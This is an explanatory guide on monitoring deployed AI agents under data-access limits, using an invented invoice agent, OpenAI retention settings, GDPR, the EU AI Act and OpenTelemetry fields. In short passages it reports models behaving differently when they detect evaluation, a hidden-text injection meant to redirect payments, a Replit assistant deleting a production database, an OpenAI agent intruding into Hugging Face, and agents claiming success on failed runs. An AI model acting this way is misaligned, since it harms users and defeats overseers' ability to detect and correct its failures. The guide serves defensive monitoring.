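# Monitoring deployed AI agents and learning from user feedback when user data is off limits

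## What monitoring a deployed agent involves and what restricted data takes away

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as databases, browsers or code, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) uses a similar definition. Once customers are using an agent, the company that built it needs to know how often it goes wrong, and why. The most direct way to find out is to read what users asked and what the agent did. Often the company can't, because a contract forbids it, privacy law limits it, or the product's design leaves nothing to read.

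Restrictions usually apply to content, meaning whatever users, agents and tools wrote or exchanged, including prompts, responses, files, and each tool's inputs and outputs. They apply less heavily to metadata, the facts about an interaction that leave out its content, such as the time, the tool's name, an error code, the duration and the cost. A trace, the step-by-step record of one run, can contain both. A run counts as a failure if the agent did not do what the user legitimately asked, or did something it was not authorised to do.

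### The companies between the model and the user

A hypothetical firm sells an invoice-processing agent to 50 client companies. The agent reads each incoming invoice, looks up the supplier in the client's accounting system and books the payment. It runs 20,000 tasks a week, of which 8,000 belong to clients that allow the firm no access to content. Two per cent of all tasks fail, or 400 a week, but the firm does not know this rate. If failures are spread evenly across tasks, 160 of them occur in tasks whose content the firm is not allowed to see.

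Each task involves four parties. A model provider trains the language model and serves it through an API, an interface that other programs send requests to. The firm is the agent developer, which builds the agent on that model and sells it. Each client is a deploying organisation, and the clerk who hands over an invoice and receives the result is the user. The EU's AI Act divides the chain in a similar way, with separate duties for model providers, system providers and deployers (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

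A model provider sees only part of what an agent does. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system model in which the provider logs the input, output, time, session and account of every model call, but cannot see the tools, the computer the agent runs on, or what the agent does in the outside world. Some customers also buy zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep prompts and responses after processing a request, with stated exceptions. Anthropic reports that it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into one session of agent work, so it studied 998,481 tool calls individually. It also could not tell whether the financial trades its model ordered ever took place. It could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent, because it is also that agent's developer.

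An agent developer writes the instructions, chooses the tools and runs the loop that connects them to the model, so it can record the full trace if its customers agree. The deploying organisation holds the invoices, ledger and bank statements and can check who was paid, but it seldom sees how the agent reached its decision. The clerk knows what she wanted and what the agent returned. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes more generally that no single actor in the chain has a complete picture of the system. A ban on reading content therefore further limits what each actor can see.

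### Why tests before release do not settle the matter

The firm tested its agent before selling it. But according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, more than a hundred experts warned in the 2026 International AI Safety Report that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict real-world performance.

One reason is that the same agent can succeed and fail at the same task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models through two sets of test tasks, five times per task, with deliberate randomness turned off where the settings allowed it. They scored each task by (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. A task that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36. Consistency was low for every model, including recent ones, so one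 passed test is weak evidence that the next run will succeed.

Tools and inputs change too, and the evidence that this harms agents' performance is mixed. Most models handled the changes when Rabanser and colleagues renamed fields and altered data formats, although the researchers caution that they tested only some of the changes agents meet in practice. Rewording the user's instruction reduced some models' performance more.

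Tools that return wrong answers without an error are harder to handle. In *SilentProbe*, Li and Guo (2026) sent 219 deliberately altered requests to live commercial services from 27 vendors. When the vendor had stated a rule in machine-checkable form, all 111 requests that broke it returned an error. When the rule was stated only in prose, 44 of 61 requests failed silently, returning the ordinary success code. Models working with these replies noticed the problem in 12% of cases, and in 41% they wrongly told the user that nothing matched. Li and Guo both have ties to Monid, the company whose platform carried the requests, so independent replication would be useful.

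Clients may also use the agent in ways nobody foresaw. A client of the invoice firm may start feeding in credit notes or photographs of receipts. People also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A short trial with new testers would miss that shift. The model may also behave differently under test, because some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and alter their behaviour to suit, according to the safety report's press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

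### NIST's definition and its six categories

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report defines post-deployment as the period after a system enters at least partial working operation, and monitoring as any measurement in that period, continuous or not, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. It covers only the system and the components the system directly interacts with, and leaves out wider matters such as adoption or economic trends. The broad definition of monitoring is useful when user content is off limits, because a weekly count of error codes or a survey of clerks qualifies as much as reading transcripts does.

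The study began with 23 papers and ended with 87. Three workshops in April and May 2025 drew 33 federal staff, 26 outside specialists and 157 participants in a session with the NIST AI Consortium. These figures add up to 216, but the appendix gives a total of over 250, and the acknowledgements mention about 200 outside experts. Nobody recorded the sessions. Two reviewers sorted the workshop notes and excerpts from the papers into six categories. The study describes what practitioners find difficult but does not measure how common or serious each difficulty is.

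| Category | Guiding question | Invented example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | The share of payments booked to the right supplier, week by week |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | How often the link to a client's accounting system times out |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and of high quality? | Whether clerks check the bookings or wave them through |
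| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | An invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to change the bank details |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Whether large payments received the second approval that the rules require |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether small suppliers wait longer for their money once many buyers use agents |

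Restricting data affects some of these rows more than others. The firm can count time-outs from metadata alone, but to know whether a payment went to the right supplier, it needs ground truth, a trusted judgement of whether a given run succeeded or failed. Rao and colleagues list the lack of good ground truth among the barriers to functionality monitoring even when data access is unrestricted.

They also list the possibility that monitoring itself infringes security and privacy as a barrier across all six categories. One workshop participant asked whether a team can establish reliability by reviewing system logs, and how to do so while preserving privacy. Removing names is not enough, because the literature they cite shows that timestamps and details of an agent's activity can help an outsider identify the user even if the agent's identifier reveals nothing about that person. More detailed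 records are more useful to the monitoring team but also expose more about the people in them. Activity logs may also contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent, and promises to business customers may prevent it from sharing other information.

### Finding failures, misuse and unauthorised actions

How much a monitoring team loses with the content depends on what it is looking for.

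Ordinary failures are the easiest to monitor. The user wanted the right result and has every reason to report a wrong one. Carefully checking a sample of a few hundred of the 12,000 open tasks would also give the invoice firm a fair estimate of how often the agent fails for its open clients, though the closed clients may differ. User reports fill part of that gap, but the people who complain are not a representative sample of those who had trouble. Errors with money deserve particular attention. On a simulated customer-service benchmark, Rabanser and colleagues found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models they tested.

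Users who misuse an agent have a reason to hide it. If a client's employee feeds the agent forged invoices to move money to a friend, every run does what he asked, so success rates won't reveal the fraud, and he won't report it. The evidence is in the documents or in a pattern across many runs. Checking only a sample of runs works poorly because a single case may matter. Victims also see little of the misuse. In an example from Chocron and colleagues, a scam agent talks with hundreds of people, each of whom sees only the persona in their own conversation. Losing access to content therefore hinders the detection of misuse more than the detection of ordinary failures, and leaves only account patterns and complaints from outsiders as evidence.

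An agent's action is unauthorised if neither the user nor the developer wanted it. Rabanser and colleagues cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Metadata is more useful for this aim. If the invoice agent may use four tools and a fifth appears in the log, something is wrong regardless of the content. But this check misses a permitted tool used for a forbidden purpose. The evidence may also be split between two parties, as it was when an OpenAI agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026. According to Chocron and colleagues, Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems, OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in an evaluation, and the source became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

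Chocron and colleagues class both accidents and harm from an agent's self-chosen goals as unintentional, because the operator is not trying to evade detection in either case. That grouping suits their purpose of tracing an agent to its owner. A monitoring team does better to separate the two, since checking actions against a permitted list can reveal an unauthorised tool call but not a payment to the wrong supplier.

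### One wrong payment

Such a payment might look like this in the invoice agent's trace. The client has two suppliers with similar names, Harlow Print (number 2017) and Harlow Printing Services (number 2071).

| Step | Metadata | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02, read invoice, success, 1.8 s | Invoice 4471 from Harlow Print, €4,180 |
| 2 | 09:14:04, find supplier, success, 0.4 s | Search for "Harlow"; results: 2071, 2017 |
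| 3 | 09:14:06, book payment, success, 0.6 s | €4,180 to supplier 2071 |
| 4 | 09:14:07, message to user, success, 0.2 s | "Invoice 4471 from Harlow has been booked for payment." |

Access to content helps most when someone checks it against the ledger. A reviewer who has the whole table can find the error by comparing the first row with the third, and the second row suggests that it happened because the agent searched for half a name and took the first result. She has to make the comparison because the closing message reads like success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed runs from simulated customer service and found that the agent had claimed success in 45% of the failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the outcome independently, the share was 3%. Language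 models that read the transcripts to judge success did poorly, scoring at most 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Advani attributes this to their reliance on confident closing words. The study's labels came from patterns in those same closing messages, though people who checked 200 of the labels agreed in 91.5% of cases.

Without the right-hand column, the Harlow run looks just like the correct runs before and after it, with four successful steps completed in about five seconds. No alarm on errors, cost or duration would go off. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the tool itself returns a well-formed reply with a success code and a wrong value. In the Harlow run, every tool worked properly and the agent chose badly, but the metadata would look the same in both cases.

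If the firm has neither column, it learns of the error only when the clerk writes three weeks later, "Harlow Print says we haven't paid them." It then knows that something went wrong at one client, but not which run to look for, whether the agent, the clerk or the bank made the mistake, or how many other payments went astray in the same way. Even so, discovery by a person who happens to look may be common. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documented 22 silent failures in a personal-assistant agent that he runs himself. People looking at the output caught roughly 70% of them, while 4,286 automated tests and the system's health checks passed during most incidents. The failures had gone unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. These figures come from one system with one operator and exclude failures nobody has noticed yet. The Harlow error came to light only because the unpaid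 supplier asked for its money. Harlow Printing Services, which had received the €4,180, had no reason to report it.

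## Settling who may see which data, and for how long

Whether the invoice firm could have found the Harlow error before the supplier complained depends on what its contract with that client allowed it to see. The firm therefore needs to start its monitoring plan by settling access before the agent goes live. It can't later inspect records that weren't kept, and a client that bought the agent on a promise of privacy is unlikely to hand over last month's invoices. There is no standard arrangement to copy. Rao and colleagues list who should monitor a deployed system among the questions that practitioners have yet to settle.

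The firm has to settle data access separately for each company in the chain. A client may forbid the firm's staff to read its invoices while the model provider, under its default terms, keeps copies of the same invoices for a month. Zero data retention at the provider doesn't stop the firm from storing complete traces on its own servers if its clients agree.

### Levels of access, from everything to nothing

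A reviewer who can see full content can diagnose errors like the Harlow payment and notice kinds of failure that nobody had thought to look for. She still needs the client's bank statement to confirm that the money arrived. The drawback is that everyone with this level of access can read suppliers' bank details.

Some companies read only the content of users who consent. They can then diagnose failures within that group, but they don't know whether it resembles everyone else. Clients with simple invoices may agree more readily than clients with messy ones. A clerk can agree to share what she typed, but the invoice also contains details of a supplier who has not agreed. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent is valid only if the person gives it freely, which is doubtful when her employer is asking.

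At the next level, only software reads the content. An automated monitor, often a language model, could compare "Harlow Print" with the name on account 2071 and flag the booking. But the firm's staff can't check the flags, so they don't know how many are false or how many errors the monitor misses. This is a serious loss, because the language models that judged transcripts in Advani's study did only a little better than guessing. Keeping people away from the text reduces exposure, but reading by software still counts as processing personal data under the GDPR and needs a legal basis.

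A more restrictive arrangement keeps only labels that software derives from the content. A label such as "Supplier name matches account: no" lets the firm count mismatches per client per week and notice a jump after an update. But someone has to choose the labels in advance. If no label covers currency, a batch of euro invoices booked in dollars won't show up, and once the text is gone, the firm can't relabel it. Labels can also reveal a good deal on their own, as "invoice concerns medical treatment" would.

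Metadata alone can show that the agent timed out or used an unapproved tool, but not that it made an error like the Harlow payment. With no data at all, the firm depends on reports from clerks, complaints from suppliers and artificial tasks, which are invented invoices with known right answers that the firm gives to the live agent.

The firm can use more than one level. For example, it could collect metadata on every task, ask its closed clients for labels, and read a sample of its open clients' tasks.

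### What the model provider keeps

Contracts with model providers turn these levels into account settings. OpenAI's API data controls, as of autumn 2026, are a detailed example. Since March 2023 OpenAI has not trained on API data unless the customer opts in, but it may still keep that data in two kinds of record. Abuse monitoring logs help it enforce its usage policies and may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers (programs that sort content into categories). Application state is the data a feature must store to work, such as a conversation that an agent can resume later.

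| Setting | Customer content in the abuse monitoring logs | How it comes to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Prompts and responses for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or protecting OpenAI's services or third parties makes it reasonably necessary | Automatically |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | None, except image and file inputs in rare cases | The customer applies and OpenAI approves |
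| Zero data retention | The same exclusion; OpenAI also disables the option to store responses on its main endpoints | The customer applies and OpenAI approves |
| Safety Retention | Content that classifiers flag as a possible violation, which staff may read | OpenAI notifies a particular customer in writing, in advance, that certain models no longer qualify for the two settings above |

OpenAI uses Safety Retention only when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It also offers Private Safety Processing, in which software checks content that OpenAI staff do not normally read.

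A company approved for Modified Abuse Monitoring or zero data retention becomes responsible for making sure that its users follow OpenAI's policies. At the invoice firm's closed clients, OpenAI no longer keeps the content and the firm isn't allowed to read it, so there may be nobody checking for forged invoices unless the contract gives the client that job.

Zero data retention also has exceptions. OpenAI still scans image and file inputs for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspect images for manual review. The scan will very rarely flag a photographed invoice, but a contract promising that no outsider will ever see any document would still be wrong. The exclusion covers "customer content" but, as OpenAI words it, not the classifier outputs derived from that content, so these labels may be kept longer than the text.

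For agents, the features that store state matter more. With zero data retention, OpenAI treats every request to its two main endpoints, the addresses to which a program sends its requests, as one not to store. Its endpoints for agents, saved conversations, uploaded files, searchable document collections and batch jobs are not eligible, and may keep content even when the customer has zero data retention switched on, in most cases until somebody deletes it. Even eligible endpoints hold some data briefly. A request that runs in the background leaves its response on disk for roughly ten minutes, and a cache that speeds up repeated prompts may keep encrypted data for up to 24 hours.

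An engineer can therefore change what OpenAI keeps even if the contract stays the same. The zero-retention setting covers documents that the invoice agent sends inside its requests. But if an update uploads invoices to the files endpoint first, they stay there until the firm deletes them or they expire. Customers can choose settings for each project, so the firm can run its closed clients in a separate zero-retention project. It can also have someone check each new feature against OpenAI's list before turning it on there.

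Some clients also want their data stored in Europe. OpenAI offers European storage only to customers with one of its restricted settings, and the promise covers only customer content. Metadata, usage statistics and the schemas that define the format of a model's replies may leave the region, so developers should keep client names out of those schemas.

None of these settings covers data that the agent sends elsewhere. OpenAI warns that when an agent uses a remote tool server or another outside service, that service's retention policy applies. If the invoice agent sends a bank account number to a verification company, that company can keep it for as long as its own rules allow, so the firm needs terms with each tool operator. The firm should also ask every model provider it uses how long it keeps content by default, who may read flagged material, which features store state, and how much notice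 it gives before changing the rules.

### Legal limits on reading and keeping

The GDPR covers personal data, which can include a contact person's name or a sole trader's bank account on an invoice, or the clerk's message to the agent. Three principles in Article 5 limit monitoring. Purpose limitation means that a company may not reuse data in ways incompatible with the purpose it collected them for. Clients hand over invoices to get suppliers paid, and checking that the agent paid the right supplier is close to that purpose. Building an unrelated product from the same invoices is much harder to defend. Data minimisation limits a company to the data its purpose requires, so a team that counts time-outs has no reason to hold invoices. Storage limitation forbids keeping data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. The GDPR sets no general retention period, so the company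 has to choose one and justify it.

Usually the client decides why and how to process its invoices, which makes it the controller under the GDPR. The firm is a processor and acts on the client's documented instructions. If the firm starts reading invoices for its own purposes, it takes on a controller's responsibilities and needs its own legal basis. Permission to monitor therefore belongs in the written instructions, with the purpose stated.

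Professional secrecy rules can be stricter. An invoice to a law firm may name the client for whom an expert wrote a report, and neither the clerk nor the supplier can waive that client's right to secrecy. In Germany, section 203 of the Criminal Code makes it an offence for lawyers and doctors to disclose such secrets. It lets them share secrets with outside service providers, but only as far as the service requires, and they must bind those providers to secrecy. Reading a random sample of invoices to improve a product is hard to fit into that exception.

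Health data, such as a laboratory bill with patients' names, falls under Article 9 of the GDPR, which prohibits processing unless a listed exception applies. US health privacy law works mainly through a contract between the healthcare organisation and its supplier. That contract does not always require zero retention. For example, OpenAI lets customers who have signed its healthcare addendum send patient information to eligible endpoints even on settings that retain some data, provided OpenAI has set up their accounts for this. The addendum does not cover live web search.

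### Duties to record, monitor and report

The EU's AI Act imposes duties in the other direction, but the main ones apply only to high-risk systems. The Act's "provider" is the company that puts an AI system on the market (here the agent developer, not the company that trained the model), and its "deployer" is the organisation that uses the system.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The recorded events must help identify risks and major changes, support the provider's monitoring, and let the deployer follow the system's operation (*Article 12*, Future of Life Institute copy). The article sets a minimum list of what to log only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the input data that produced a match. For other systems, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record,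 according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*.

Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, according to the text from the Future of Life Institute. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control and apply unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Deployers must also monitor the system according to its instructions, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and tell the provider immediately about any serious incident. Employers must inform affected workers before introducing such a system.

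The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance after the sale, throughout its lifetime. This monitoring must be in proportion to the technology and its risks. The data may come from deployers or other sources.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These are incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives a general limit of 15 days from when the provider, or where applicable the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider may send an incomplete report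 first. It must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the search for causes.

None of this binds the invoice firm at present. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvia's central bank, lists the areas of use that can make a system high-risk, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. Paying invoices is not on the list, but employment is, so a developer whose agent screens job applicants would have to prepare.

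The 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave such developers more time. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Articles 12, 19 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their area of use, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A separate guide, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, gives the original dates as 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

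The dates for Articles 72 and 73 are less clear. The Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act's Chapter III, but these two articles are in Chapter IX, and the Future of Life Institute's copy of Article 73 still gives August 2026. Latvijas Banka gives December 2027 and August 2028 for incident reporting. The later dates fit the structure of the Act better, because both articles concern only high-risk systems and the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish its guidance and template for monitoring plans. A developer that expects its agent to count as high-risk would still be prudent to have a reporting procedure ready now.

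### Do the duties and the limits conflict?

On paper, the AI Act and the GDPR seldom conflict. The amended Article 2(7) states that EU data protection law applies to personal data processed under the AI Act, and that the Act does not affect the GDPR. The Act's retention rules also defer to data protection law. Because Article 12 does not specify which data most systems must log, a developer can satisfy both laws by logging little and keeping it for six months. It can log the time, the tool, the result and a reference number, and store any content separately for a shorter period. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, a training chapter hosted on an EU site, gives compatible advice. It recommends access controls on what users enter and says that users should know if a company logs or reuses their data.

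Such a thin log may not be enough. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls fall short where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation and weak oversight. If so, logs would have to show more about the people involved. But a developer could record much of this as events rather than text, such as whether the clerk opened a booking before approving it and how long it stayed open.

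Both six-month duties cover only logs under a company's control, so a developer can lawfully avoid having to keep logs by arranging not to hold any. Unless the contract then requires the client to hold them, the evidence may not exist anywhere. Article 25 of the Act, as amended, partly addresses this by requiring a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, including the model's supplier, on the information and technical access the provider needs.

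The other difficulty is that the content that would explain an incident may be gone by the time anyone discovers it. Late discovery does not breach the reporting deadline, which runs from awareness. The clerk reported the Harlow error after three weeks, and some failures in Wu's single system went unnoticed for 60 days. A client that deletes traces after 14 days would have lost the record of the agent's search in both cases. It would still have the invoice and the booking, because accounting law generally makes companies keep those for years, so it could prove that the payment was wrong but would struggle to explain why.

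Legislators have not created a general exemption for monitoring. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, lets companies process sensitive data, such as health information, to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data would not suffice, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once they have corrected the bias. No similar permission covers searching for ordinary failures. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that proposals to amend the GDPR itself were still under negotiation when the Omnibus took effect. The European Commission has published draft guidance and a template for reporting serious AI incidents (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latvijas Banka's summary says that the draft also covers coordination with other reporting regimes.

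### An access table for the invoice agent

Writing the decisions down shows which ones haven't been made. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, the privacy professionals' association IAPP observes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover their AI systems, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. A useful table therefore covers a single agent and names the people who have access.

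The table below is an invented example in which the firm builds on OpenAI's API, with closed clients in a zero-retention project and open clients on the default settings. Closed clients keep their own traces for 90 days, which leaves a 30-day margin over the 60 days in Wu's case. The firm keeps metadata for six months to compare periods before and after an update. Six months is also the AI Act's minimum, although that requirement does not apply here.

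| Data | Who may read it | Purpose | Retention | Legal or contractual basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full traces, open clients | Two named reviewers at the firm | Checking a weekly sample for failures | 30 days | Client's written instructions under the GDPR |
| Full traces, closed clients | One named person at each client; nobody at the firm | Explaining a reported error | 90 days, in the client's own storage | Client's own responsibility as controller; contract bars the firm |
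| Model provider's copies, open clients | OpenAI, under its own terms | Detecting abuse | Normally up to 30 days | OpenAI's default terms, which the firm discloses to clients |
| Model provider's copies, closed clients | Nobody, apart from OpenAI's stated exceptions | None in normal operation | None, apart from short-lived caches and the exceptions | OpenAI's approval of zero data retention |
| Account numbers sent to a bank-verification service | The service's operator | Confirming that an account exists | 30 days | Separate agreement with the operator |
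| Labels, such as "supplier name matches account: no" | Firm's monitoring team | Counting likely errors by client and week | Six months | Client's written instructions, listing each label |
| Metadata | Firm's monitoring team and engineers | Finding time-outs and calls to unapproved tools | Six months | Client's written instructions |
| Clerks' error reports | Firm's support staff and the two reviewers | Correcting the payment and finding the cause | One year after the case closes | Support terms in the client contract |
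| Invoices and ledger entries | Client's accountants and auditors | Bookkeeping; ground truth when someone disputes a payment | The period that national law sets | Client's duties under accounting and tax law |

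## Recording an agent's actions without storing the content of its work

Clients are most likely to release metadata, of all the records in that table, for every task. How much the firm can learn from it depends on which facts the metadata includes about each step.

### What organisations running agents do now

Most organisations with agents in production keep some record of what the agents do, but fewer check whether the work is correct. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* is based on 1,340 responses to a public survey in November and December 2025. Of the respondents with agents in production, 94% had some form of observability, meaning records that let them follow what a system is doing, 71.5% could inspect individual steps and tool calls, and 44.8% ran evaluations on live work. LangChain sells tracing software and 63% of its respondents worked in technology, so companies in other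 industries may well record less.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and 306 survey responses collected between April and November 2025, 86 of them about systems in production or pilot use. The evaluation figures come from 31 respondents, of whom 74% relied on people to check the agent's work, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Every interviewed team that used a language model as a judge also had people review some of its verdicts. Most agents (68%) took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. The researchers recruited partly through their own networks and warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

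People usually have to read an agent's output to check it, and 69% of the agents in the survey retrieved confidential data. The interviewed teams handled privacy through contracts that stop the model provider from training on that data. Such a contract doesn't help a developer whose own staff aren't allowed to read the data. At the invoice firm's closed clients, the clerk can still check each booking, but the firm learns nothing from her check unless some record of it leaves the client.

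### One record per step

The record should have the same fields for every step. The program that runs the agent's loop can fill them in as it handles each tool call. The language model shouldn't write the record, because its account of a run can be wrong, as the closing messages in Advani's study often were.

For the Harlow payment, the firm would store four facts about the whole run: run number R-83F1C9, client 17, agent version 3.2.1, and a start time between 09:00 and 10:00 on a given date. It would then store one row for each step. The whole example is invented, including the costs and the permission rule.

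| Step | Started after | Tool | Status | Retries | Duration | Cost | Permission | Matches found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | Read invoice | Success | 0 | 1.8 s | €0.012 | Not required | – |
| 2 | 2 s | Find supplier | Success | 0 | 0.4 s | €0.003 | Not required | 2 |
| 3 | 4 s | Book payment | Success | 0 | 0.6 s | €0.004 | Asked; granted by rule 3 | – |
| 4 | 5 s | Message to user | Success | 0 | 0.2 s | €0.002 | Not required | – |

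The last column gives the number of suppliers that the search returned, without their names. With this number, the Harlow run no longer looks like every other run. The firm can list the runs in which a search found several suppliers and the agent booked a payment without asking the clerk which one she meant. Many runs on that list will be correct, but the client's staff can check a short list more easily than a whole week's runs.

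Even a sparse record reveals something about the content. If rule 3 lets the agent book payments under €5,000 without asking, anyone who knows the rule and sees it cited in the record can tell that the invoice was below that amount. The firm should therefore show each client the complete list of fields and their possible values before it starts collecting records.

The run number should be random, because if the firm derived it from the invoice number, anyone holding the invoice could find the record. The booking tool should write the run number beside the ledger entry, and the closing message to the clerk should include it. When she reports three weeks later that Harlow Print still hasn't been paid, she can quote the number. The firm then knows which run to look at, and the client can open the full trace in its own storage.

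Every field that isn't a number, time or identifier should take its value from a fixed list. *Agent System Operations* (2026) includes a sample log from a refund agent with a free-text message about how the agent divided up the request. That message is harmless, but the same field could hold a customer's name and the reason for the refund. Error messages carry the same risk, so "Supplier Harlow Print not found" can stay in the client's storage while the firm receives only the code SUPPLIER_NOT_FOUND.

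The firm also needs records of the runs that went well. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that calculating a failure rate requires a record of exposure, such as the number of tool calls or hours of work, as well as a count of failures. If time-outs rise from 40 to 60 a week while tasks rise from 8,000 to 12,000, the rate is still 0.5%.

Some commercial agents already export records of this kind. According to Niemi, of the software company Elastic, Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork emit five types of event: model requests, errors from the model's API, tool results, user prompts, and decisions on whether a tool may run. The decision event records whether approval was automatic or came from the user, so the invoice firm could count how many payments a clerk approved and how many went through by rule.

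### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises the records software produces about its own operation. A company that uses its format can change monitoring tools without rewriting its agent. The basic unit is a span, a timed record of one operation, and linked spans form a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* names the fields for calls to models and tools, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds fields for the agent itself, such as its version.

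| What the firm wants to record | OpenTelemetry field | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Run number | The trace's own ID; `gen_ai.conversation.id` for a whole session | On, if available |
| Agent version | `gen_ai.agent.version` | On, if available |
| Tool name | `gen_ai.tool.name` | Recommended |
| Status | `error.type` | Only when a step ends in an error |
| Duration | Start and end of the span | On |
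| Tokens, the units of text that determine cost | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` and `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | Recommended |
| Retries, permission, cost in money | None among the tool-call fields | The firm adds its own |
| Tool inputs and outputs | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` and `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Off; opt-in |
| Prompts and responses | `gen_ai.input.messages` and `gen_ai.output.messages` | Off; opt-in |

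The missing permission field makes it harder to identify unauthorised actions. TinyFish's company publication *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* criticises the conventions for identifying the software that ran but not who authorised it or within what limits.

Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, tools "SHOULD NOT" capture instructions, inputs and outputs by default, but should let users switch capture on. A developer can leave the content unrecorded, put it on the spans, or store it elsewhere and put only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems with sensitive data, because the developer can then set different access rules for the content. At a closed client, that storage can belong to the client, so the firm's engineers would see the reference but couldn't open the content.

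The recommended default doesn't guarantee that a product leaves content out. An earlier version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* allowed tools to capture prompts as long as users could turn this off, and the newer version tells existing tools not to change which version of the conventions they emit by default. Content can also escape through a hook, a piece of code that developers attach to upload content to separate storage. The conventions say the hook should work independently of the capture switches, so an engineer who turns those switches off may leave an upload running.

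Even products from the same company can differ in what they record. Niemi reports that Anthropic's Claude Code redacts prompts and tool arguments unless an administrator chooses to include them, while Cowork's export includes user prompts, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring*. LangSmith, LangChain's tracing product, records the input and output of each model call, according to *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026). Before connecting any of these products to a closed client's agent, the firm should send an invented invoice through it and search everything that arrives for the supplier's name.

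A second check at the point of collection protects against wrong settings. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing that always collects usage figures, such as token counts and tool durations, but collects prompts and tool arguments only from users who opt in. Each span carries a mark of the user's consent, and the collector, the program that receives the spans, strips the content from any trace without that mark, even if the agent is still running with settings from before the user withdrew consent. The invoice firm could apply the same rule by client and run the collector inside the client's network, so that the firm never receives content if somebody switches on its collection by mistake.

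The field names may still change. *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) lists the conventions' overall status as "Development", and *NovaFabric* (2026) found no tagged releases as of 28 August 2026. *NovaFabric* also reports that the field for the model provider has a new name. If the firm's weekly report still used the old name after an update, the count would drop to zero even though nothing had happened to the agent. The firm should stay on one version of the conventions and test its reports before switching to another.

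### What happens after the run

Some of the best evidence about a run appears after it ends, in systems that the agent doesn't control. The accounting systems of the invoice firm's clients record reversed payments. A support desk can see when a customer reopens a ticket, and a software team can see when a test fails or somebody reverts the agent's code. These systems need to send only the run number, the type of event, the date and a reason code, such as "wrong payee".

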